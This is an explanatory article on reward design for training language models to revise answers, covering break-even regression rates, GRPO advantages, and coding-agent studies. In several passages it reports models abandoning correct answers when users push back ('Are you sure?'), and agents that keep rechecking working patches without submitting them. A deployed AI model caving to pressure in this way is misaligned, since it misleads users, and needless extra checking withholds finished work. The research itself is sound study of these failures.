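# Partial-credit and pass-fail rewards for training models to revise their answers without breaking what was correct

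## Revising an answer over several turns, and how training scores it

In refinement, a large language model writes a first answer, called the draft, and then one or more revised versions, each in its own turn with the earlier versions still in the model's input. A revision may repair the draft by correcting something that was wrong. It may also cause a regression by making something wrong that was right, as when fixing one bug in a program introduces another.

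Developers can train models to refine their answers with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a checker gives each one a score, called the reward, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely. A pass-fail reward is 1 if the answer passes every check and 0 otherwise. A partial-credit reward gives some credit to an answer that passes only some of the checks. A change reward depends on how much better or worse the new version is than the previous one. These rewards treat regressions differently, which can determine whether the trained model revises carefully or stops revising. Most of the evidence comes from code, where gains and losses can be counted with tests, and from math problems with checkable answers.

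### The refinement episode

An episode is one pass through a problem, and the shortest kind consists of the problem, a draft, an instruction or some feedback, and a revision. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the model must find the remainder of (n+2)(n+4)(n+6). The draft correctly reduces the product to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192, but then gives the remainder of 192 as 1, when it is 3. The model then receives a fixed instruction that there might be an error in the solution and that it should correct the error if there is one. The revision replaces the 8 with a 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and arrives at 3. The model isn't told whether the draft was right, so it has to work that out from the draft alone.

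Episodes for code often run longer. *Beyond Binary* (2026), a study of rewards for code generation, treats the episode as a decision process. At turn t the model's input, or state, is

s_t = (x, y₁, o₁, …, y_{t−1}, o_{t−1}),

where x is the problem, each y is a program the model wrote, and each o is the feedback from running that program on the tests. The episode ends once a program passes the whole test suite or the turns run out. This stopping rule has a consequence for regressions. The model never gets to revise a fully correct program, so only partly correct work can get worse. In the setting of Kumar and colleagues every draft goes through a second turn, including the drafts that were right.

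Outside feedback between the draft and the revision makes a large difference. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, called revision without external or human feedback "intrinsic self-correction". They found that existing techniques lowered reasoning performance without oracle labels, which tell the model whether an answer is correct and had guided some earlier experiments. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the literature up to May 2024 and found that revision worked well with reliable outside feedback. Large-scale fine-tuning could also make it work, but prompting a model to criticise itself had succeeded only on unusually suitable tasks. Later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found that unaided revision produced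 large gains for some models and losses for others. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that an improvement that depends on outside feedback is not evidence that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

*RLEF* (2024) tested how much feedback helps a model revise code. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, to revise programs using the results of public tests. With three attempts per problem, it then solved 16.0% of the test set, compared with 10.2% for the original model. When the researchers withheld the test results and only asked for another try, the trained model solved 10.9%, so nearly all of the gain from training disappeared. On the validation set, the trained model solved 17.2% with feedback and 12.2% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model, so somewhat more of the gain there may not depend on feedback.

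### Four transitions and the break-even rate

If a checker marks every answer as right or wrong, a revision has four possible outcomes: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to wrong. Only right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right revisions change accuracy. Let a be the share of drafts that are right. Let p be the chance that a revision corrects a wrong draft, estimated as the share of wrong drafts that become right. Let q be the chance that a revision spoils a right draft, estimated as the share of right drafts that become wrong.

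Names for p and q vary across papers. Zhang calls p the recovery rate and q the harm rate, while Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls them the correction and corruption rates. Other papers report 1 − q, the share of correct answers that stay correct. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, call p the "critique score" and 1 − q the "confidence level". *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) uses "recovery rate" for p and "retention rate" for 1 − q.

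Kumar and colleagues instead report both kinds of change as shares of all problems, which makes their numbers easy to misread. Before their training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of drafts right on a mathematics benchmark, and revision changed the answers to 15.8% of all problems from right to wrong. Dividing 15.8 by 52.6 gives q ≈ 0.30, so the model spoiled nearly a third of its correct drafts.

The net effect of one round of revision follows from simple counting. Out of N problems, aN drafts are right and (1 − a)N are wrong. Revision repairs (1 − a)pN of the wrong ones and spoils aqN of the right ones. The change in accuracy is therefore

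(1 − a)p − aq.

Reitich stresses that this is an accounting identity, not a model. It holds exactly if p and q come from the same problems as a. It also shows why accuracy before and after revision, which papers report most often, is not enough to determine how many correct answers a revision broke. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after one unaided revision. Reitich notes that only nine drafts were wrong, so the model could have made anywhere from zero repairs and eight regressions to nine repairs and seventeen regressions.

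Revision pays only if (1 − a)p is greater than aq, or

q < p(1 − a)/a.

The share of correct drafts that revision can spoil without lowering accuracy falls quickly as drafts improve. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 drafts right (a = 0.9) and revision repairs 30 of the 100 wrong ones (p = 0.3). It breaks even if it spoils 30 of the 900, so the share it spoils, q, must stay below about 0.033 for revision to help. At q = 0.05, the model spoils 45 and loses 15 correct answers overall. A weaker model with the same p and q but only half its drafts right would repair 150, spoil 25, and gain 125.

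| Draft accuracy a | Highest tolerable q if p = 0.3 | Highest tolerable q if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.300 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.100 | 0.333 |
| 0.90 | 0.033 | 0.111 |
| 0.95 | 0.016 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.010 |

The last column shows the extreme case in which revision corrects every wrong draft. Even then, a model that gets 95% of its drafts right loses accuracy if it makes more than one in 19 of its correct drafts wrong.

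Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo's drafts were 93.6% accurate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In revision, the model repaired 23.9% of its wrong drafts and spoiled 3.2% of its right ones. That regression rate was small but still above the break-even rate of about 1.6% at that draft accuracy, so accuracy fell to 92.1%.

The table holds p fixed as a rises, but p may change in real models. The problems that a strong model still gets wrong are presumably the hard ones, so p may well fall, and q may fall too. Both rates also depend on the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that urging the model to look for errors raised both p and q, while urging confidence lowered both. So p and q are best read as properties of a particular model, revision instruction and set of problems.

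If the repair rate p and the regression rate q stay constant over many rounds, accuracy moves towards p/(p + q), the point where repairs and regressions balance. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.05, this is about 0.857. A model that starts at 0.5 rises towards that figure and one that starts at 0.95 falls towards it, each closing 35% of the remaining gap per round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and found that curves predicted from a single round closely matched five rounds of actual revision. They showed the model only its latest answer each time, which makes constant rates more plausible than if it could see its whole history. On this account, more turns do not help a model that regresses too often, because the limit depends on the ratio of q to p and not on the quality of the draft.

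### The reinforcement learning behind the rewards

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary, of which revision needs only a part. The policy is the model under training, regarded as a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given input. In the second turn of an episode that input includes the draft. The return of a turn is the sum of the reward at that turn and the rewards that follow, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

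G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used such a return to train a model that writes and refines GPU kernels, small programs that carry out heavy computation on graphics chips. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a baseline. Suppose the first two versions fail and the third is correct and exactly as fast as the baseline. The scores are then 0, 0 and 1.3, and with γ = 0.4, the value they chose for the final run, the returns are 0.208, 0.52 and 1.3. The failed first version gets a small return because a correct version came later. Baronio and colleagues had also tried giving each turn only its own score, but then useful early attempts got no reward.

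Policy-gradient methods turn returns into updates. The model samples an output y in state s, and training changes the model's parameters θ in proportion to

(G − b) · ∇ log π_θ(y | s).

The gradient on the right is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more likely. The factor in front sets the size and sign of the step. G is the return, and b is a baseline, typically an estimate of the average return in that state. Their difference, the advantage, measures how much better this output did than usual. If all returns lay between 10 and 11, training without a baseline would raise the probability of every output it sampled, and it would take many samples to separate the good outputs from the bad. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state reduces the noise in the updates without changing the expected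 update.

Many training runs also penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. This is called a KL penalty because it uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Kumar and colleagues use such a penalty. Baronio and colleagues set it to zero so that their model could move freely away from its starting point, and Lambert notes that many training runs for reasoning models now do the same.

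Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. Group-relative methods instead sample several answers to one problem and compare them with each other. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other samples and does not divide. Within one group, the advantages from the two methods differ only in scale. For four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, while RLOO gives 1 and −0.33.

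Under GRPO, the size of an answer's advantage depends on the other rewards in its group. A single right answer among sixteen gets an advantage of about 3.9, but if half of the sixteen are right, each right answer gets only 1. A single wrong answer among sixteen gets about −3.9, so a rare failure draws a strong correction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that if all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Adding the same amount to every reward in a group also leaves the advantages unchanged.

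Refinement complicates the choice of group, because revisions start from drafts of different quality. Baronio and colleagues sampled sixteen episodes of four turns for each task and normalised all 64 returns together. A revision of a strong draft may then have an above-average return even if it improved the draft very little. Comparing only revisions of the same draft would avoid this, but would require sampling several revisions of each draft.

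### A program with ten tests

A revision can do both good and harm only if the answer can be partly right. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests and the draft passes seven. Revision A keeps those seven and passes one more. Revision B fixes all three failing tests but breaks two that the draft passed. Revision C breaks four and fixes none, and Revision D passes all ten. Each test goes through one of the four transitions separately.

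| Revision | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

Judged as a whole, the program is wrong before and after revision in A, B and C, and only D repairs it. A and B both end with eight tests passing, although B broke two that had passed before and A broke none.

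## How often revisions break correct work

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that unaided revision lowered accuracy on questions with a single final answer. Most newer measurements come from coding agents, language models with software that lets them read files, edit code and run commands. A coding agent changes a whole project at once, and the project's existing tests then show what the change broke.

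The 2026 studies discussed here all tested existing models instead of training one to revise, though the models' developers may already have given them practice at fixing their own code. The rates therefore show how much correct work general-purpose models lose when they revise, but not which reward for revision works best. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, counted regressions before and after training a model to correct itself.

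### Twenty requests on the same code

The most detailed measurement comes from Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They turned stretches of real change history from 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. For each request, a language model wrote a specification from the tests that the project's developers had added at that point. The agent saw the specification but not the tests. It handled each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous one. After each submission, a separate program ran the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, along with the project's older tests, and the agent never learned the results. The agent therefore revises its own code at each request, but the goal changes each time, whereas in refinement it stays the same.

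Ten agents attempted each chain eight times. Cuadron and Gupta counted a regression whenever a test passed before a submission and failed after it. Their regression rate is the share of attempts with at least one regression, even if the agent later repaired it. The rate ranged from 22.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 42.8% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. If the risk was the same at every request, these figures correspond to about 1.3% and 2.8% per request, which would be easy to overlook in a test of one request.

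An agent's completion rate, the share of chains whose final code passed every hidden test, is a poor guide to how often it broke passing tests along the way. Claude Fable 5 completed 51.5% of its chains and GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI, completed 51.2%, but Fable 5 broke a passing test in 40.5% of attempts, compared with 30.1% for GLM-5.3.

Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain later passed, most of them within one or two requests. These percentages include tests of new behaviour that had never worked, so they don't measure how often agents repaired regressions alone.

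Cuadron and Gupta also examined the 4,787 requests that failed in the agents' first attempts. In 1,403 of them, the agent broke a test that had passed before. A score based only on tests of the new behaviour would have counted 1,153 of these (82%) as successes, because the agent passed all the new tests. Agents mostly broke their own earlier work. A judge model classed as regressions 1,251 failures in which a previously passing test broke, and 1,111 of these involved tests from an earlier request in the same chain.

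In one chain, GPT-5.6 gave a library for command-line programs three new decorators, which are pieces of Python that attach extra behaviour to a function. Two of them could register a command when used alone. The next request was to make all three work together on one function, and it did not mention using them alone. GPT-5.6 saw in the project's history that the decorators were new, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote two of them so that they only stored settings. The new test passed, but two tests from the previous request failed from then until the end of the chain. Four other models broke the same two tests.

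Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault. A second model re-ran the doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. The software around a model also affects its regression rate. On a subset of 58 chains, GLM-5.3-Flash's rate was 26% with the main experiment's software and between 36% and 62% with three alternatives, so the figures are best read as results for a model and its software together.

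### When the agent hears that its code is wrong

Another experiment by Cuadron and Gupta is closer to refinement. Whenever an agent failed one of the first 19 requests, it received the same specification again, with a message that outside verification had failed but no explanation of what was wrong. It then had one chance to fix the code before the next request.

Chain completion rose by 1 to 22 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for seven of the ten models. Agents also repaired more of their newly failing tests by the end of the next request, 28% to 60% with the message compared with 8% to 30% without it. But the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. It rose for all ten models, though the interval excluded zero for only four. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this increase to the fresh conversation, in which the agent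 has to rediscover its own work before it can repair it. The extra editing may also contribute, since each repair round is another chance to break something.

More informative feedback increased both repairs and regressions. When the message also named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round, up from 16.8% with the bare message, and broke a previously passing test in 12.0% of rounds, up from 7.2%. For GPT-6.1, the repair rate rose from 12.6% to 37.1%, and the share of rounds with a regression rose from 4.9% to 12.6%. The agents changed more code when they knew which tests had failed. In question answering, Yang and colleagues' prompts to look for errors also led models to fix more wrong answers and break more correct ones.

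Cuadron and Gupta also sent the bare message as a false alarm, at random after correct submissions. This gives a direct estimate of q, the chance that a revision spoils a correct draft. In this version, the agent revised its code in the same conversation where it had written it. Over more than 2,000 false alarms each, GPT-5.6 broke 1.4% of its correct submissions and GPT-6 Astra broke 1.7%. Both edited the code nearly every time and usually left it working. After true alarms in the same runs, they repaired 28.7% and 38.1% of their failures, respectively.

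At these rates, repairs and regressions balance when a fraction p/(p + q) of submissions are correct, which is about 95% for both models. Sending the message after every submission, right or wrong, would therefore increase the number of correct submissions if fewer than about 95% were already correct.

The balance shifts if the agent has to start a fresh conversation, where false alarms led agents to break a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases. After a bare message, Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of failures and GPT-6.1 repaired 12.6%. Comparing these repair rates with how often each model broke a passing test after a false alarm gives a break-even accuracy of roughly 64% to 79%. The estimate is rough because the repairs and the false alarms come from different runs. Results for whole chains show a similar pattern. When Opus 5.5 received a false alarm after half of its correct submissions, it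 broke a passing test in 44 of 100 chains, compared with 28 when every alarm was true and 20 when there were no alarms. It completed 67 chains with false alarms, 76 with only true alarms and 69 with none.

An agent that could recognise its own correct work would ignore a false alarm. But when Cuadron and Gupta asked the ten models whether finished implementations were correct, the models were right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

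### What other coding benchmarks count

Many coding benchmarks use two sets of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the change, while pass-to-pass tests already pass and must still do so. A regression is a failed pass-to-pass test. Some researchers count the failed tests, while others count the patches (sets of code changes), projects or whole series of tasks that contain a regression.

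In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks on one open-source framework for numerical computing and recorded how often a patch broke at least one existing test. The share of patches that broke a test fell from 27.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 16.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 28.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 36.7% for GPT-5.4, then fell to 23.6% for GPT-5.5, although the share of tasks passed rose each time. The increase for GPT-5.4 amounts to 17 patches out of 199 and could be partly chance. The task descriptions told agents not to run the test suite, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use, where an agent can check its change and correct it.

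The choice between counting tests and counting patches can change the conclusion. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) ran a small open-weight model on 100 real software issues. It produced 86 patches, which together broke 6.08% of the pass-to-pass tests, and 26 of the patches (30.2%) broke at least one. The researchers then gave the model a map showing which tests depended on which files, so that it could run the relevant ones before submitting. The share of broken tests fell to 1.82%, a 70% reduction, but 25 of 74 patches (33.8%) still broke at least one test.

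Two issues account for 390 of the 407 test failures that the map appeared to prevent. On one, the original model broke all 322 tests and the model with the map broke 12. On the other, the original model broke all 80, while the model with the map submitted no patch. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the map can prevent rare, large failures than that it reduces ordinary regressions. When Alonso and colleagues instead told the model to write tests first, without saying which existing tests were at risk, the share of broken tests rose to 9.94%, again mostly because of a few issues on which every test failed.

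In that experiment, no patch both fixed its issue and broke a pass-to-pass test. Cuadron and Gupta found the opposite, that in most requests with regressions the agent had done what it was asked to do. If regressions occur only in patches that fail anyway, a training reward for the new behaviour alone already gives those patches no credit. The zero result came from a small, heavily compressed model that resolved only 31% of the issues, so it may not hold for stronger agents.

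Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *FEATUREARC* that regressions were uncommon. They tested ten agents on 73 tasks. Each task was to build a software feature in two to ten stages, with hidden tests after each stage and at the end. Among runs in which every stage had passed its tests of new behaviour, 7.3% ended with some of that behaviour broken. Among runs whose complete feature worked at the end, 3.3% had broken something older. Undetected mistakes from earlier stages did more harm, contributing to 72.9% of the failures in later stages.

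The second of those regression figures excludes the roughly 70% of runs in which the feature did not work at the end. Pass-to-pass tests failed in 11.1% of all runs. The tasks were also short, averaging 3.6 stages. At the regression rate of 1.3% to 2.8% per request estimated for Cuadron and Gupta's agents, about 5% to 10% of chains that short would contain a regression. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their headline figures.

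A low regression rate can also mean that an agent did very little. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested seven combinations of model and software on 120 tasks that each required changes to several projects. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed all pass-to-pass tests in 95.9% of the projects, the best result of the seven, but passed all fail-to-pass tests in only 16.6%, the worst. In about half of its failed tasks, it identified a necessary change but never made it. GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's own coding software passed all pass-to-pass tests in 91.0% of projects and all fail-to-pass tests in 65.6%.

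The type of task also matters. With that combination, 95.4% of projects kept all their pass-to-pass tests when the task was to fix a bug, but only 86.7% did when it was to add a feature.

| Source | What the rate is a share of | What counts as a regression | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta | Attempts at a chain of 20 requests | A passing test broke at any point | 22.9–42.8% |
| Yan and Kjolstad | Patches | At least one existing test fails | 16.1–45.2% |
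| Alonso and colleagues, without the map | Patches | At least one pass-to-pass test fails | 30.2% |
| Alonso and colleagues, without the map | Pass-to-pass tests | The test fails | 6.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, *FEATUREARC* | All runs | At least one pass-to-pass test fails at the end | 5.5–20.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, *FEATUREARC* | Runs whose complete feature works | At least one pass-to-pass test fails at the end | 3.3% |
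| Wang and colleagues, *WideSWE* | Projects that needed changes | At least one pass-to-pass test fails | 4.1–15.8% |

### Documents and answers outside code

Long series of edits damage other documents too. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on editing work from 52 professional fields, including coding, crystallography and music notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content by the end of 20 interactions, and other models did worse. That is a compounded average loss of about 1.4% of the remaining content per interaction, but the errors were rare and severe, so a single edit could ruin a large part of a document that the previous edit had left intact.

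*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports how often a Qwen and a Llama model changed their answers to questions with a single right answer when the user pushed back. The pushback took four forms: simple doubt ("Are you sure?"), an appeal to authority, an emotional appeal and social pressure. Across all four, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0%. At those rates, pushback lowers accuracy for any model that gets more than about a quarter of its first answers right.

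Of the four challenges, simple doubt ("Are you sure?") is the closest to a neutral request to check again, though it still hints that something is wrong. It was not always the least harmful. For Qwen, the odds of losing a right answer were 2.7 times as high after simple doubt as after an appeal to authority. For Llama, an emotional appeal did the most damage, with odds four times those after simple doubt.

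Larger models may do better. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which covers eight models from two families, the rate of losing correct answers fell relative to the rate of recovering wrong ones as models grew. The two rates became equal at about 7 to 8 billion parameters, although the researchers had predicted that losses would dominate at every size. At equal rates, a model that starts out more than half right still loses more answers than it recovers.

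In the same experiments, the results depend on how a lost answer is defined. A model under pressure may switch to a wrong answer, or it may withdraw the right one without committing to another. For Qwen-1.5B, one of the eight models, an emotional appeal caused fewer switches than simple doubt. When withdrawn answers also counted as losses, the emotional appeal caused more losses than simple doubt, although this second difference could be due to chance.

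Newer models also differ in how they react to pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 replays on eleven frontier models and compared each scripted line of pushback with a control that left the line out. How models ranked when the user asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to how they ranked when the user only challenged their answer, so a model that withstands a false claim may still give way when the user merely questions it. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any work.

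## What a pass-fail reward notices and what it misses

In the ten-test example, a pass-fail reward gives Revision D a 1 and Revisions A, B and C a 0. The draft would also have scored 0, so the reward doesn't penalize Revision C for breaking four tests that the draft passed.

Suppose the four revisions form one group in training. GRPO then penalizes A, which broke nothing, as much as C. Without D, all the rewards in the group would be equal and the model would learn nothing from them, even though A is better than C.

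### Regressions that do lower the score

The reward does penalise the loss of a fully correct answer if the final version is the one that counts. Suppose that every draft gets one revision and the checker scores only the revision. With a share a of drafts right, a repair rate p and a regression rate q, the average reward is

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p.

Breaking a correct answer lowers this reward by one point and fixing a wrong one raises it by one point, so the reward equals the accuracy after revision. In the earlier example, with a = 0.9, p = 0.3 and q = 0.05, the reward is 0.885. Training can raise the reward by lowering q.

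For software projects, the checks can also cover behaviour that worked before the agent started. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with a reward of 1 only if the patch passed all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks an older feature gets no reward. If the reward had depended only on the new behaviour, agents would have earned it despite most of the regressions that Cuadron and Gupta counted.

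Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent trained with a similar 0-or-1 reward, "to keep things simple", on a selected sample of both kinds of test. During training, the agent began to find and run the project's existing tests before submitting a patch. Together AI reports this as an anecdote, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect from a reward that includes pass-to-pass tests. A regression in a test outside the sample still would not lower the agent's reward.

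### Losses among answers that are still wrong

Under the rule of Song and colleagues, a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of 300 older tests scores 0, the same as a patch that fixes nothing and breaks all 300. The reward gives the same score to every patch that falls short of complete success, and most regressions in a hard task happen in those patches.

Over several turns, such a loss can lower the reward indirectly. In *RLEF*, the episode ends with a reward of 1 if the last program passes all the tests and −1 if it fails any. There is no discounting, so the return of every turn includes the final reward. Suppose a program passing eight tests has a 20% chance of becoming fully correct in the last turn, while a program passing three has a 5% chance. Their average final rewards are −0.6 and −0.9, so over many episodes, revisions that break tests would get a somewhat lower average reward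 than revisions that don't. But most episodes end in −1 either way, so it takes many of them to detect the difference, and such a loss in the last turn doesn't change the reward at all.

*RLEF* describes a related problem from early experiments, in which the model sometimes wrote invalid code in the turns before the last one. The reward therefore includes a penalty of 0.2 for each invalid response, but it has no corresponding penalty for tests that stop passing. Training also led the models to make larger edits between turns, whereas the original models had often repeated their previous program. Larger edits helped them repair more errors, but also create more chances to break code that worked.

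This reward also doesn't favour a good first draft over a late recovery, since a success in the third turn gets the same reward as one in the first. Training improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score with revision, but its score for three independent attempts fell from 11.8% to 9.7%. The 70-billion-parameter model improved at both, so training with this reward doesn't always make drafts worse.

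### Groups in which every answer fails

Group-relative methods learn from differences between answers to the same problem, but on hard problems a pass-fail reward often gives every answer the same score. If a model solves a problem with probability s, and its n attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. At s = 0.05, every attempt fails in 81% of groups of four, the number Song and colleagues sampled, and in 44% of groups of sixteen. A learned critic has the same difficulty, because once it correctly predicts failure, each new failure has an advantage close to zero.

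Together AI reports that training on two other collections of software tasks brought limited improvement, often with many groups in which no attempt succeeded. Developers commonly respond by choosing problems of moderate difficulty. Song and colleagues made several attempts at each issue with other models and kept only the issues with both successes and failures. For most issues, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. Filtering this way makes training more efficient, but it also discards the problems that a model almost always solves, which have the most correct drafts to protect during refinement.

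Another approach is to keep the failed problems and add feedback. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) first samples a group of answers to a mathematics problem without any feedback. If some are right and some wrong, it applies ordinary GRPO. If all are wrong, a person or a model summarises what went wrong and suggests how to fix it. The model being trained then answers again with that feedback inserted into its reasoning, and the loop continues until at least one answer is right or the turns run out.

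Sometimes the feedback makes every new answer right, which again leaves no differences in reward within the group. In that case, Li and colleagues pair right answers from the new group with wrong answers from the previous group, and train the model to raise the probability of the right ones relative to the wrong ones. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, their method averaged 46.3% over eight benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for plain GRPO. Some of that gain may come from the written feedback itself, since an existing method that also trains on critiques averaged 42.8%.

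Strictly speaking, *MulFeRL* has the model write new answers instead of editing a draft, because the next turn includes the feedback but not the earlier answers. The reward still ignores partial progress, so a group of answers that improves from hopeless to nearly right remains a failed group.

### Episodes that end at the first right answer

*MulFeRL* allows another attempt only when every answer in the group is wrong, so right answers are never revised. Other methods stop each episode separately, but they also give right answers no second attempt.

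In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix a model's tendency to repeat wrong answers, which ordinary single-turn training had produced. When their single-turn model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave exactly the same answer all five times in about 70% of cases. They instead trained over several turns, with only a message to try again after each wrong answer. A right answer ended the episode immediately, with no message confirming it. Accuracy over several turns rose by up to 14% compared with single-turn training.

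*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of episode but collects all the episodes in advance from a fixed model. Training then imitates only the last answer in each episode because, in an episode that stops at the first success, every earlier answer was wrong and should not share the credit. Each last answer has a weight proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the episode's return and a smaller β favours high returns more strongly. With β = 0.5, for example, a success worth 1 would weigh about 7.4 times as much as a failure worth 0.

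| Source | When revision stops | Reward | What comes before a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLEF* | The public tests pass, or after three attempts | 1 if all public and private tests pass, −1 otherwise; −0.2 for invalid code | Programs that failed a public test |
| Liu and colleagues | First right answer, or turn limit | Less for later success; penalty for repeated answers | Wrong answers |
| Mu and colleagues | First right answer, or turn limit | Less for later success; penalty for repeated answers | Wrong answers |
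| Li and colleagues, *MulFeRL* | Any right answer in the group, or turn limit | 1 or 0 | Feedback on a group of wrong answers |

In *RLEF*, the model receives the results of the public tests, while the private tests are held back for the final score. A program can therefore pass the public tests, which ends the episode, and still fail the private ones. But a program that goes on to another turn has failed at least one public test, so it must be wrong. None of the four training loops has the model reconsider a correct answer.

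The formula for the average reward makes the omission plain. With two turns and no discount for late success, stopping at the first right answer gives

a + (1 − a)p.

The regression rate q does not affect the reward in this loop. In the same example, suppose training makes the model more likely to change its answers, raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 and q from 0.05 to 0.2. The reward rises from 0.93 to 0.95, but if the model revises every draft in actual use, its accuracy falls from 0.885 to 0.77.

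Whether q really rises depends on how the habit carries over to right drafts, which the model never meets in training. There are reasons to expect that it might. Within the loop, a request to try again is perfect evidence of a mistake, so a model does well to abandon its previous answer every time. Liu and colleagues and Mu and colleagues reinforce this with the penalty for repeated answers,

λ(1 − E/T),

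where E is the number of different answers, T is the number of turns and λ sets the strength. Five identical answers cost 0.8λ and five different ones cost nothing. Since the first right answer ends the episode, every repeated answer in the loop is a repeated mistake, and the penalty makes sense there. A user who asks "Are you sure?" about a right answer has left the loop. The main success measure of Liu and colleagues would not reveal any harm from this, because it counts a problem as solved if any of five answers is right.

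If the same reliable checker is available during use, the omission does not damage whole answers. A programmer with a full test suite can stop asking for changes once the suite passes, just as the training loop does. The omission causes trouble when revision is automatic or when the person asking for it doesn't know whether the draft is right. Kumar and colleagues train for that situation by sending every draft to a second turn.

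### Agents that have to stop themselves

Coding agents trained in the manner of *SWE-Master* do get practice handling answers that are already correct, because no outside checker interrupts them when their patch becomes correct. The agent edits files, runs commands and decides when to submit, and hidden tests then score the final code. An agent that finds the right fix and then breaks it gets a reward of 0.

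Song and colleagues found that their agents had trouble stopping. Early in training, about 20% of runs ended because the agent had used up its turns or its text allowance without submitting anything. Those runs scored 0, the average reward declined and training eventually collapsed. When the researchers tested the unsubmitted code, about 24.3% of these runs had solved the issue, so roughly 5% of all runs scored 0 despite having a working solution. Song and colleagues blame a lack of confidence. Some agents kept checking a patch that already worked, and others wrote tests too strict for them to satisfy.

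The remedy was to submit the current code automatically when a run reached its limit and to give half the normal reward if all the tests passed. For example, in a group of four runs, one agent might submit a correct patch, another might write a correct patch but never submit it, and two might fail. Song and colleagues calculate each run's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other three from its own. Under the original reward, the unsubmitted solution gets an advantage of −0.33, the same as the two failures, so training discourages the steps that solved the issue. With the half reward, it gets about +0.17, while the submitted patch gets +0.83 and the failures −0.5.

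This reward changes the incentive to keep working. An agent with a correct patch earns 1 by submitting it, 0.5 by continuing to the limit without breaking it, and 0 by breaking it. A patch that fails even one test still gets 0, so there is no partial credit for passing some of the tests. In the reported run, the reward then rose steadily. Reinforcement learning as a whole took the larger model from 57.8% to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues. Even so, the trained agent used more turns than before, and many of its runs lasted 120 to 140 of the 150 turns allowed.

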